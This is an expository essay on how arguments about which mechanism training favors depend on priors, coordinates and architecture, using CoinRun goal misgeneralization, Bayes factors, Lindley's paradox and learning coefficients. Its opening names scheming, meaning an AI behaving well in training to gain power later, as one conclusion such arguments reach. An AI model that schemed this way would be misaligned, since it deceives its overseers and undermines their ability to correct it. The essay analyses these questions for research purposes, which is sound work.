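# How claims about which mechanism a neural network learns depend on the prior, the initialization and the architecture

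## What it means to say that training favors a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. Those examples rarely determine how the network behaves on other inputs. Two trained networks can agree on every training example and still use different mechanisms, or internal procedures for turning inputs into outputs. The difference then appears only on inputs unlike the training examples. To predict which mechanism a network will learn, researchers often argue that training favors the simplest one that fits the data. One such argument concludes that training favors scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for other goals. All of these arguments compare models, and the result of a model comparison can depend on assumptions made before looking at any data.

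### An agent that learned to move right

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that aimed to move right would earn the same reward as one that aimed to reach the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The result held across several random seeds.

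A raw success rate would not reveal that an agent ignores the coin, because such an agent often bumps into it while moving through the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small gap may reflect only greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training process had produced two different stand-ins for the coin.

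When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The 2% result is a little surprising, since an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training, a policy with the wrong goal is still nearly optimal.

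Langosco and colleagues say that the agent learned "move right", when the data allowed either mechanism, because "move right" appears to be easier to learn. That is a claim about what training favors, and we need to define some terms to explain what it means.

### What happens in training

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Its architecture is the fixed plan for combining weights and input, including the number of layers, the width of each one and which values feed into which. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training data. At each step, gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. Practitioners usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent,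 or SGD. The initialization is the set of starting weights, normally drawn at random.

In the coin game, reward replaces the loss. Once fully learned, the two mechanisms earn equal reward on the training levels, so that reward can't explain why training favors one over the other. The explanation must be the architecture, the initialization or the path that gradient descent takes.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior odds

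Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep score between hypotheses. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before any data. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. For two hypotheses the rule is short:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Suppose an observer thinks, before watching an agent play, that it is four times as likely to have learned "reach the coin" as "move right". The prior odds for "move right" are then 1 to 4. The observer watches a thousand ordinary training levels, and the agent gets the coin in all of them. This outcome is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The observer then moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. If a right-moving agent misses the coin in 45% of such levels and a coin-seeking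 agent in 5%, the Bayes factor is 45/5 = 9, the posterior odds are 9 to 4, and the probability of "move right" rises from 20% to about 69%.

The 45% and the 5% were given here, but a hypothesis usually has free parameters, and its likelihood depends on their values. Its score is then the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible parameter values, weighted by the prior. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) describes this as the prior mean of the likelihood. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods.

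### Three meanings of "favored"

The claim that training favors a mechanism may mean any of three things. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define each formally in terms of the function f that a network computes.

- Prior mass, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, with no training at all. This is the function prior.
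- Posterior mass, P(f | S), is what remains after throwing away every random draw that fails to fit the training set S. For a function that fits, it equals P(f) divided by the total prior mass of all functions that fit. For any other function it is zero.
- Frequency among training runs is the share of runs, each from a fresh random start, in which the optimizer (SGD or a relative) ends at f.

A claim that holds for one of these can fail for the others. The numbers in this table are invented:

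| Mechanism | Fits training levels? | Prior mass | Posterior mass | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | no | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Move right | yes | 6% | 75% | 40% |
| Reach the coin | yes | 2% | 25% | 60% |
| Everything else | no | 2% | 0% | 0% |

A different mechanism has the largest value in each of the last three columns. The data eliminate "stand still", and the two mechanisms that fit keep their prior ratio of 3 to 1 in the posterior, as the definition requires. So a proof comparing the prior mass of two mechanisms also holds for their posterior mass, provided that both fit the data exactly. No such rule connects posterior mass to the results of training runs, because gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point instead of drawing weights at random until some fit. The set of starting points that lead to a mechanism can be much larger or smaller than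 the set of weights that implement it.

Mingard and colleagues tested how closely the probability that training finds a function matches that function's posterior probability. They trained a network up to a million times on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, labeled odd or even, and recorded how each trained copy labeled 100 further images. Of about 10^30 possible labelings, a few tens accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same few tens dominated the posterior, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The team concluded that the function prior explains most of what SGD finds. They had to approximate the posterior by a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but the agreement is still impressive on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude.

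This is less reassuring when the dispute is between two mechanisms. In the table, the odds go from 3 to 1 for "move right" to 3 to 2 against it, a change by a factor of 4.5, which is well within a factor of ten.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a wider gap. It used small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which made it possible to estimate how many weight settings fit the training images and how well those settings do on new ones. With 30 training digits, the typical network that fit the data got 28.5% of new digits right, while networks trained by gradient descent averaged 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as data grew, which helps to explain why earlier studies had disagreed. But both teams tested on images of the same kind as the training images, and neither measured whether the posterior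 and training agree on inputs where two mechanisms give different outputs, which is the case that matters for the coin.

A strong version of the claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this likely false for real networks. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which training favors whole low-loss regions of weight space in proportion to their prior mass.

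### Why flexible models pay a penalty

Simplicity arguments are appealing in large part because the marginal likelihood penalizes flexible models even when the prior odds are equal.

Under a rigid model, an agent always goes to the right end of a level. Under a flexible model, it always goes to one particular landmark out of ten, one of which is the right end, and each landmark has prior probability 1/10. If the agent goes to the right end on the first level, the Bayes factor is 10 in favor of the rigid model, because the rigid model gave this outcome probability 1 and the flexible model gave it 1/10. The flexible model fits just as well with its parameter set to "right end", but it is penalized for the prior probability it spread over the other nine landmarks. This penalty applies only once, so the factor stays at 10 if the agent goes to the right end on later levels, which both models now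 predict with certainty.

The general reason is that every model has a total probability of one to spread over possible datasets, as *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) illustrates with three curves of equal area. A model that covers more datasets has to give less to each. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, compare a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, for data that lie on a line. Both can fit, but random coefficients almost never turn the polynomial into a line. For one parameter they give an approximation:

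marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of widths is the Occam factor. In the landmark example it is 1/10.

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares a quadratic and a cubic law for a falling object using four measurements. The successive measurements favor the quadratic law by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, for a combined factor of about 120. Most of this support comes from the third measurement, because the first two roughly fix the quadratic law's two parameters. The quadratic law therefore makes a precise prediction for the third, while the cubic law still has one parameter undetermined.

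The same arithmetic applies within a single network if we treat each mechanism as a model whose parameters are the weights. If a mechanism works only when many weights lie in narrow ranges, each of those weights contributes a small ratio of widths, so the mechanism has little prior mass.

Mattei points out that Bayesian model comparison contains two versions of Occam's razor: the automatic penalty, and a decision to give simpler models higher prior odds, which Harold Jeffreys, a founder of the method, called the simplicity postulate. Anyone who argues from simplicity ought to say which of the two they are relying on, because the postulate is an assumption rather than a result of the calculation. Lotfi and colleagues warn that the marginal likelihood evaluates a model as it was before being fitted to the data, averaging over all its settings, including bad ones that a little data would rule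 out. It can therefore be wrong about which trained network will do best on new data.

### The choices behind every such claim

Anyone who claims that training favors a mechanism has made six choices, often without noticing.

- The width of the prior. Fowlie's factor of 120 assumes a wide prior on the cubic coefficient. With a narrow enough prior the comparison is a tie, and with an extremely wide one the simpler model wins almost whatever the data, an effect that statisticians call Lindley's paradox.
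- The coordinates. Spreading probability evenly over a number is different from spreading it evenly over its square, though both can look like neutrality.
- The language in which simplicity is measured. An equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes. "Move right" is short in a language with a word for directions, and "reach the coin" is short in a language with a word for coins.
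- The architecture. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, the most accurate of the functions they found gained both posterior mass and training runs.
- The initialization. It supplies the prior over weights and also the point from which gradient descent sets out, and a change that barely affects the prior over functions may still affect the route.
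- The optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, may partly undo an architecture's preference for simple functions.

A ranking of features found in one setting does not always hold in another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, using the same learning algorithm as Langosco and colleagues and a broadly similar kind of network. These agents tended to favor shape over color. When two training stages shared a feature, reversing their order could change what the agent pursued.

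Theory has not yet settled even the smallest version of the coin game. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reduces the game to one dimension and asks how often a trained network will follow "move right" when the two goals conflict. For linear policies, the simplest kind, a theorem shows that the outcome is determined by how the designer encodes the level as numbers, and that the initialization makes no difference. Levine lists the question as open for a network with a hidden layer only two units wide.

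## Choosing the width of the prior

The width of the prior is the easiest of the six choices to study, because one short formula gives its whole effect in the simplest statistical test, a test of whether an unknown average is exactly zero. Harold Jeffreys worked out the test's properties in the 1930s, and statisticians still disagree about what they mean. The formula is worth deriving because counting the weights that must be set correctly for a mechanism to work leads to a very similar one.

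### A test with one unknown number

Suppose someone measures a quantity n times, and each measurement is an unknown mean μ plus random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The null hypothesis, H0, is that μ is exactly zero. The alternative, H1, is that μ is some other number, which leaves μ as a free parameter that needs a prior. A common choice is another normal distribution, centered on zero, whose standard deviation τ is the width of the prior. A larger τ makes values of μ far from zero more probable under H1.

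Only the average of the measurements, x̄, matters for the comparison. Under H0 it scatters around zero with variance 1/n. Under H1 the mean itself varies too, which adds τ² to the variance. Each hypothesis thus assigns a probability density to the observed average, and the Bayes factor in favor of the null, BF01, is the ratio of the two densities. Two abbreviations shorten the result. The first is z = √n × x̄, which expresses the average in units of its standard error, 1/√n. The other is k = nτ², the variance of the prior divided by the variance that noise gives to the average. Then

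BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))

The square root is the ratio between the widths of the two bell curves. It favors the null for its narrower prediction, so it is the reciprocal of the Occam factor. The exponential penalizes the null for fitting badly. It equals 1 when the average is exactly zero and shrinks as z grows, but it can never fall below exp(−z²/2), the likelihood of μ = 0 divided by that of the best-fitting μ. The square root has no upper limit, so for any data, a large enough k makes the Bayes factor favor the null.

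Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives an example with 50 measurements and z = 2, so the average is about 0.28. If H0 is true, an average at least this far from zero has a probability of 4.6%, so a significance test at the conventional 5% level rejects H0. The Bayes factor, however, depends on the prior width τ. The observed average has a density of 0.38 under the null. Under the alternative, its density is 0.46 with τ = 0.8 and 0.26 with τ = 1.5, because the wider prior puts more probability on averages far from the observed one, such as 1 or 2. The Bayes factors (null over alternative) are therefore 0.83 and 1.47. Both calculations are correct, but widening the prior changes the result from weak evidence for an effect to weak evidence against it.

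### More data or a wider prior

Once z is fixed, n and τ enter the formula only through their combination k. The same change in the Bayes factor can therefore come from collecting more data or from widening the prior:

| k = nτ² | Measurements, if τ = 1 | Prior width, if n = 50 | BF01 at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 | 13.5 |

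Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, gave the null a prior probability of one half and calculated its posterior probability for results exactly at the 5% level in increasingly large samples. The posterior probability was 16% with 10 measurements, 50% with about 300, 85% with 10,000 and 95% with about 100,000. With about 100,000 measurements, then, a significance test rejects the null while a Bayesian is 95% sure that the null is true. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had derived this conflict by 1935 and returned to it in many papers, which is why it is now named after both men.

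At a fixed level of significance, a larger sample supports the null more strongly because the same z corresponds to a smaller effect. With 50 measurements, z = 2 means an average of 0.28, and with 5,000 it means 0.028. Wagenmakers and Ly illustrate this with draws, with replacement, from a bag of ten white and black balls. Drawing 120 white balls in 200 tries and drawing 9,690 in 19,000 are about equally significant departures from an even split (p is about 0.006 for both). In the larger sample, though, only 51% of the draws are white. The number of white balls in the bag must be whole, and 51% is much closer to the 50% expected with five than to the 60% expected with six.

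The break-even point, the z at which the Bayes factor equals 1, grows slowly with sample size, roughly as the square root of ln n. With τ = 1, it is about 2.2 for 100 measurements and 3.7 for a million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes the whole paradox to the ln n term rather than to a defect in either school of statistics.

Lindley had used a flat prior over an interval of length I, but forgot that its height must be 1/I for the total probability to be one. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out in the same year. With the correction, the posterior probability of the null depends on I and approaches 1 as I grows, whatever the data. Bartlett called that a "silly answer". Lindley admitted the error and apologized, according to an editorial note that Wagenmakers and Ly cite. Jeffreys had already written in 1935 that someone with no information about the range of a parameter could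 never infer a difference, however many observations they had.

Many statisticians use "Lindley's paradox" for both effects. *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) argues that only the effect of sample size deserves the name, and proposes "Bartlett's anomaly" for the effect of width. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) treats the two readings as mathematically equivalent, which they are in this formula. The distinction still matters in practice because the analyst chooses the width, while the sample size is a fact about the experiment. The effect of width is therefore the greater concern when judging a claim about simplicity.

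### Where the verdict turns

Lovric's paper on reversals finds the exact width at which the favored hypothesis changes. At k = 0 the prior under H1 has no width, the two hypotheses coincide and the Bayes factor is 1. If z is larger than 1 in size, widening the prior at first helps the alternative. The Bayes factor falls until k = z² − 1 and rises without limit from there. It must therefore cross 1 exactly once more, at a value k* that is the flip point. Setting the formula equal to 1, taking logarithms and multiplying through by 2(1 + k*) gives

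(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z²k*

At z = 2 the solution is k* ≈ 49.4. With 50 measurements, this corresponds to a prior width of about 0.99, between the two analysts' choices of 0.8 and 1.5.

The curve is lowest when τ² = x̄² − 1/n, so the alternative does best when the width of its prior roughly matches the size of the observed effect. In the example, this width is about 0.24 and the Bayes factor is 0.45. Even an analyst who chose the most favorable width after seeing the data would get odds of only 2.2 to 1 for an effect. Because the evidence was weak to begin with, a modest change in the prior could reverse it.

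Stronger evidence is much harder to reverse, as Lovric's flip points show:

| z | p-value | k* | Flip point for τ at n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.134 | 5.82 | 0.34 |
| 1.96 | 0.050 | 41.58 | 0.91 |
| 2.00 | 0.046 | 49.44 | 0.99 |
| 2.50 | 0.012 | 510.72 | 3.20 |
| 3.00 | 0.003 | 8,093.08 | 12.72 |

For large z the equation reduces to k* ≈ exp(z²), so the flip point grows very quickly as z increases. At z = 5 and n = 50, the conclusion would flip to the null only at a prior width of about 38,000. Lovric's theorem covers every result with z above 1, but for a result like this one the reversal would not happen in practice.

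A large study with a marginal result is the opposite case. Lovric takes 5,000 measurements with z = 1.96, so the average is 0.028. The flip point is now only about 0.09, and nearly any conventional prior is wider than that. A width of 0.707, the default scale in popular software, gives a Bayes factor of 7.3 for the null, and widths of 1 and 2 give 10.4 and 20.7. Only an analyst who expected tiny effects from the start, and so chose τ = 0.05, would find slight evidence for the alternative, with a Bayes factor of 0.62. Across these widths, the Bayes factor varies by a factor of 33.

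The same problem arises with a Cauchy prior, which leaves much more probability far from zero than a normal prior does and is the shape that the software actually uses. Lovric repeated the calculation with this prior for z = 2 and n = 50. A scale of 0.6 gave about 0.9, and a scale of 1 gave about 1.3. The default scale of 0.707 was almost exactly at the point where the conclusion flips.

### What statisticians conclude from it

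Lindley blamed the significance test, arguing that a result at the 5% level is not a fixed amount of evidence because it can accompany strong doubt about the null in a small sample and strong support for it in a large one. This argument requires a null hypothesis that could be exactly true, and Lindley gave an example from genetics. Two genes show no linkage if they lie on different chromosomes. In a species with twelve chromosomes of similar length, roughly eleven in twelve pairs of genes lie on different chromosomes, so the hypothesis of exactly zero linkage deserves most of the prior probability.

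Robert doubts that the growing conflict describes any real experiment. As data accumulate, z does not stay put. If the null is true, z keeps fluctuating around zero, and if the null is false, z grows without limit. In both cases the Bayes factor ends up favoring the true hypothesis. Lindley's own paper contains a good illustration. In a set of telepathy experiments, one subject made 9,410 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, when chance would give about 7,420. The sample was large, but the posterior probability of pure guessing came out near 10^−140. (The comparison included no hypothesis for cheating.)

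Robert worries more about the width of the prior. Someone who claims complete ignorance about μ under the alternative has no grounds for ever choosing the alternative, because it then assigns practically no probability to any particular result. In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015), Robert objects that the scale of the default Cauchy prior "has no particular reason to be set to 1". Robert would replace the Bayes factor with a method that treats the data as a mixture of the two models and estimates the proportions, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a choice between them. Lovric wrote the paper on reversals in response to Robert's call for a study of the scale's effect, and concluded that Bayes factors are a poor default measure of evidence for exact null hypotheses. Lovric points out that two analysts with the same data will always agree on the p-value but may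 disagree even about which hypothesis the Bayes factor favors.

Objective Bayesians hope to find a rule that sets the width without relying on anyone's opinion. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) shows that an infinite width can't work, even though it would be the natural way to express having no opinion. If the prior odds stay fixed while the width grows, the test always favors the null. If the prior probability of the null shrinks at the same rate as the width grows, the null ends up with a prior probability of zero and a posterior probability above zero, which is incoherent. If it shrinks faster, the test always rejects the null. Villa and Walker instead choose a finite width at which the Bayesian test rejects a true null at a chosen rate, such as 5%.

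Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, looks for a prior under which the Bayes factor does not depend on sample size at fixed z. The only candidate gives equal probability to every tenfold range of effect sizes: as much to 0.01–0.1 as to 0.1–1 or 1–10. Its total probability over all possible sizes is infinite, so the analyst has to cut it off at a smallest and a largest plausible effect. Between those limits the Bayes factor hardly changes as the sample grows, but the paradox returns once the data point to an effect below the lower limit. The effect of widening a prior also depends on its shape. Widening this prior hurts the alternative less than widening a bell curve does, and if the two limits move apart evenly on a logarithmic scale, the Bayes factor for the alternative never drops below about one quarter.

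Both proposals are useful, but the analyst still has to choose an error rate for Villa and Walker's or two limits for Fowlie's. Fowlie says the limits should come from real information about what μ means.

The width of a prior can also be seen as a substantive claim that the analyst has to defend. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) states that different priors encode different hypotheses. The two analysts got different answers because the one with τ = 0.8 tested "no effect" against an effect that is as likely as not to be smaller than 0.54, while the one with τ = 1.5 tested it against an effect that is as likely as not to be smaller than 1.01. On this view, an analyst cannot defend a losing prior by saying afterwards that it was too wide. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that one can say so after every small effect, and then no data could ever count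 in favor of a null hypothesis.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* defends the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior. A Bayes factor is the same whether the analyst processes the data all at once or one item at a time. In one-at-a-time processing, the posterior after each item becomes the prior for the next, and the individual Bayes factors multiply to the correct total only because each one depends on the prior used at that step.

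Treating the width of a prior as a claim seems the most useful way to judge arguments about simplicity. Whoever makes such an argument should give a reason for the width and include a sensitivity analysis that shows the results for other widths a reasonable person might choose. Lovric's objection still applies when those widths lie on both sides of the flip point. They probably do in the example with 50 measurements, and the right conclusion there is that the data do not settle the question.

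### From one mean to the weights of a network

In Lindley's paradox for the test of a mean, a wider prior counts against only the alternative hypothesis, because only the alternative has a free parameter. This does not carry over directly to two mechanisms in one network, such as "move right" and "reach the coin". Both are regions of the same weight space under a single prior, so widening that prior lowers the probability density around both.

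Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that the paradox is not materially different if the null hypothesis is spread over a small interval instead of being exactly zero. Wagenmakers and Ly replace the exact zero with a narrow bell curve of variance g0, and give the alternative a wider one of variance g1. As the sample grows at fixed z, the Bayes factor for the null still rises, but only to √(g1/g0), which is about 4.5 for variances of 0.05 and 1. The limit is the same if the data stay fixed and both priors widen by the same factor. So when both hypotheses have one adjustable number and their priors widen together, the odds approach a finite limit.

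Mechanisms in a network need not have the same number of demands on the weights, and that brings the problem back. Suppose a mechanism works only if a certain weight lies within a small distance δ of a required value w0. Random weights come from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, which is now the width of the prior. The probability that a random draw meets this requirement is about

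0.8 × (δ/σ) × exp(−w0² / (2σ²))

If σ is large compared with w0, the exponential is close to 1, and the probability for a single weight is of order δ/σ. If the mechanism needs m such weights, all independent, and the other weights can take any value, the probability of meeting every requirement is of order (δ/σ)^m, so doubling σ divides it by 2^m.

Doubling the prior's width σ lowers the prior probability of two mechanisms by the same factor if they constrain the same number of weights, so their odds don't change. If one mechanism constrains 20 fewer weights, each doubling multiplies the odds in its favor by 2^20, or about a million. Since both mechanisms fit the training data, their posterior odds change by the same factor.

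The test of a mean is the special case with one constraint, since H1 has one free parameter and H0 has none. When k is large, √(1 + k) is close to τ√n, which is the width of the prior divided by the standard error of the mean, 1/√n. This suggests that if the tolerances in a network also shrink in proportion to 1/√n, four times as much data would halve them and change the odds as much as doubling σ.

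In the previous section's invented example, "move right" had three times the prior mass of "reach the coin". Suppose that recognizing a coin takes 20 more constrained weights. If the width σ doubles, the odds for "move right" go from 3 to 1 to about 3 million to 1. If σ halves, they become 350,000 to 1 in favor of "reach the coin". The odds flip when σ falls just 5% below its original value, and nobody who argued from the 3 to 1 ratio could justify their choice of σ that precisely.

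Changing the width of the prior can reverse which of two mechanisms it favors, even when the ratio of their prior masses is in the billions. Suppose one mechanism has 30 strict constraints (δ = 0.01) and another has 50 looser ones (δ = 0.1). Leaving out the factors of 0.8, their prior masses at σ = 1 are 10^−60 and 10^−50, so the mechanism with more constraints is favored by ten billion to one. At σ = 10 the masses are 10^−90 and 10^−100, and the mechanism with fewer constraints is favored by the same ratio. The two are equally likely at a σ of about 3.2. Counting constraints therefore identifies the favored mechanism at σ = 10 but not at σ = 1, while comparing how strict they are identifies it at σ = 1 but not at σ = 10.

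### What the calculation assumes

These numbers come from a heuristic whose most important assumption is that rescaling the unconstrained weights doesn't change the character of the function. This assumption can fail because a wider prior also enlarges the weights that the mechanism supposedly doesn't depend on. A weight that is harmless anywhere between −1 and 1 may well interfere at 10. It would then have to be constrained too, so the number of constraints m would depend on the prior's width σ.

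The tolerances may also change with σ. In some networks, multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any classification. The required values and the tolerances then grow in proportion to the weights, so δ/σ stays constant and doubling σ doesn't change the odds. A ReLU network without bias terms behaves this way, because scaling its weights only multiplies its output by a constant. In a tanh network, however, widening the prior pushes the units toward the flat ends of their response curve. Depending on the architecture, doubling σ might therefore change the odds by a factor of a million or not at all.

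The calculation also assumes that σ is large compared with the weights the mechanism needs. When it is not, the exponential matters, and a wider prior helps. For a required weight of 3, increasing σ from 1 to 2 makes a suitable draw about 15 times as likely. The probability is highest when σ equals the size of the required weight, much as the alternative in Lovric's test did best when its prior matched the observed effect. So as the prior widens, a mechanism with many constraints but large weights can at first become more likely relative to a simpler one, and then less likely.

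A mechanism may have many copies in weight space. If it uses three hidden units with distinct roles in a layer of 100, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ways to place them, which is nearly enough to cancel the effect of doubling σ once in the example with 20 constraints. Because the number of copies does not depend on σ, it shifts the σ at which the odds flip but not how fast the odds change with σ. Overlapping constraints do change that rate, because two requirements that tend to hold together count as fewer than two.

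Measuring these masses would be better than counting constraints by hand. Scherlis and Belrose's method estimates the probability that a random draw from a Gaussian or uniform prior lands in a region around a trained network where its behavior stays nearly the same. They found that this probability, or volume, shrinks during training and is smaller for networks that overfit than for networks that generalize. They take this as a sign that the estimates at least correlate with the true volumes, but a correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate ratio between two mechanisms. Still, running the method on both mechanisms at several values of σ would give a first indication of whether their odds change as steeply as the constraint count implies.

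## Choosing coordinates and a prior density for the weights

The coordinates for the weights have to be chosen before the width of the prior. The same network function can be expressed in different coordinates, and a prior that is flat in one set can be uneven in another.

### Flat in one set of weights, peaked in another

Take a network that multiplies its input by a single weight w, with a flat prior between −1 and 1. The probability that w lies within 0.01 of zero is 0.01. Now split the weight in two, so that the network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, each with a flat prior between −1 and 1. The network can compute exactly the same functions as before, with w = ab. But the product falls within a distance t of zero whenever |a| is below t, and also whenever |a| is larger and |b| is below t/|a|. Adding the two cases gives

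P(|ab| < t) = t + ∫ₜ¹ (t/a) da = t(1 + ln(1/t))

For t = 0.01 this is about 0.056. With three factors the probability is t(1 + L + L²/2), where L = ln(1/t), which is about 0.16 for the same t.

The extra probability near zero comes at the expense of larger values. Suppose that one mechanism needs this connection to be off (w near 0) and a rival needs w near 0.5:

| The weight is | P(within 0.01 of 0) | P(within 0.01 of 0.5) | Odds for "off" |
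|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 to 1 |
| a × b | 0.056 | 0.0069 | 8 to 1 |
| a × b × c | 0.162 | 0.0024 | 67 to 1 |

All three rows describe the same set of functions, and all three priors are flat. An analyst could choose a prior on a and b that gives their product a flat prior, but it would have to give little probability to small values of a and b, and few people would call that neutral. So a claim that a mechanism has more prior mass "under a flat prior" means little unless its author names the coordinates.

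### The volume near a minimum

Singular learning theory offers a measure of simplicity that is nearly independent of such choices. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the theory, which Watanabe largely created. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same predictions, or if the loss around its minimum is not shaped like an ordinary bowl. Nearly all neural networks are singular, and the textbook formulas for large samples fail for them.

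The theory starts from the excess loss K(w), which is the amount by which the average loss at the weights w exceeds the lowest possible loss. Next comes the volume V(ε), the prior probability that randomly drawn weights have an excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and Watanabe shows that it always does so in the same way:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which matters much less, and c is a constant. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain λ as the number of bits needed to find weights with half the excess loss. When λ is small, getting closer to a perfect fit takes few bits.

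For simple losses we can work out the volume by hand. In this table every weight has a flat prior between −1 and 1:

| Loss | V(ε) | At ε = 10^−4 | At ε = 10^−8 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | √ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 0.056 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 | 1 |
| a⁴b² | 2ε^(1/4) − √ε | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

The loss a² + b² is a quadratic bowl with a single minimum, so its learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights, 2/2 = 1. The loss a²b² is zero along two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, so far more weight settings have near-zero loss, and λ is 1/2. Watanabe gives rules that cover both cases. When two losses depend on separate weights, the learning coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two.

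The first two rows have the same λ, even though their volumes at ε = 10^−4 (the 0.01 and 0.056 from the start of this section) differ by a factor of 5.6. The product's extra volume near zero grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, which affects the multiplicity (m = 2 instead of 1) but not the exponent. Judged by λ alone, a connection in the two-factor network is equally simple whether it is off or set to 0.5, though the flat prior favors "off" by 8 to 1.

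In other networks λ does reflect the difference. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a network that multiplies its input x by a, raises the result to the power r and multiplies by b, to give the output b·a^r·x^r. If the true output is zero, λ is 1/(2r), and if it is a nonzero multiple of x^r, λ is 1/2. The last row of the table is the case r = 2.

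### From volume to posterior odds

After n examples, weights with excess loss K have a likelihood about e^(−nK) times that of the best weights. The posterior therefore nearly ignores weights whose excess loss is much more than 1/n. What remains near a minimum is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) apart from logarithms. Taking minus the logarithm, and restoring the likelihood of the best weights, gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

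F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

L is the average loss on the training examples at the minimum, and log is the natural logarithm. The bounded term stays roughly the same size as n grows.

The test of a mean in the previous section is a special case. For a large sample, the logarithm of its Bayes factor in favor of the null is about

½ log n + log τ − z²/2

The alternative has one free parameter, so λ = 1/2, while the null has none, so λ = 0. The effect of sample size that Lindley described is the ½ log n term. The prior width τ appears in log τ, which doesn't grow with n and so belongs to the bounded term. The theory usually drops the bounded term, which is the source of Bartlett's objection and of every flip point in that section.

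When two solutions have equal loss, the nL terms cancel and the odds in favor of the one with the smaller λ grow like n^(λ₂ − λ₁). Jin (2026, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*) proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ, and illustrates this with a worker trying to explain a disappointing career. The worker's model has two unknowns between 0 and 1, ability q and circumstances c, and predicts two outcomes, q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant. Both outcomes average zero, which the model can explain in two ways. Either ability is zero and circumstances can be anything, or ability and circumstances both equal d.

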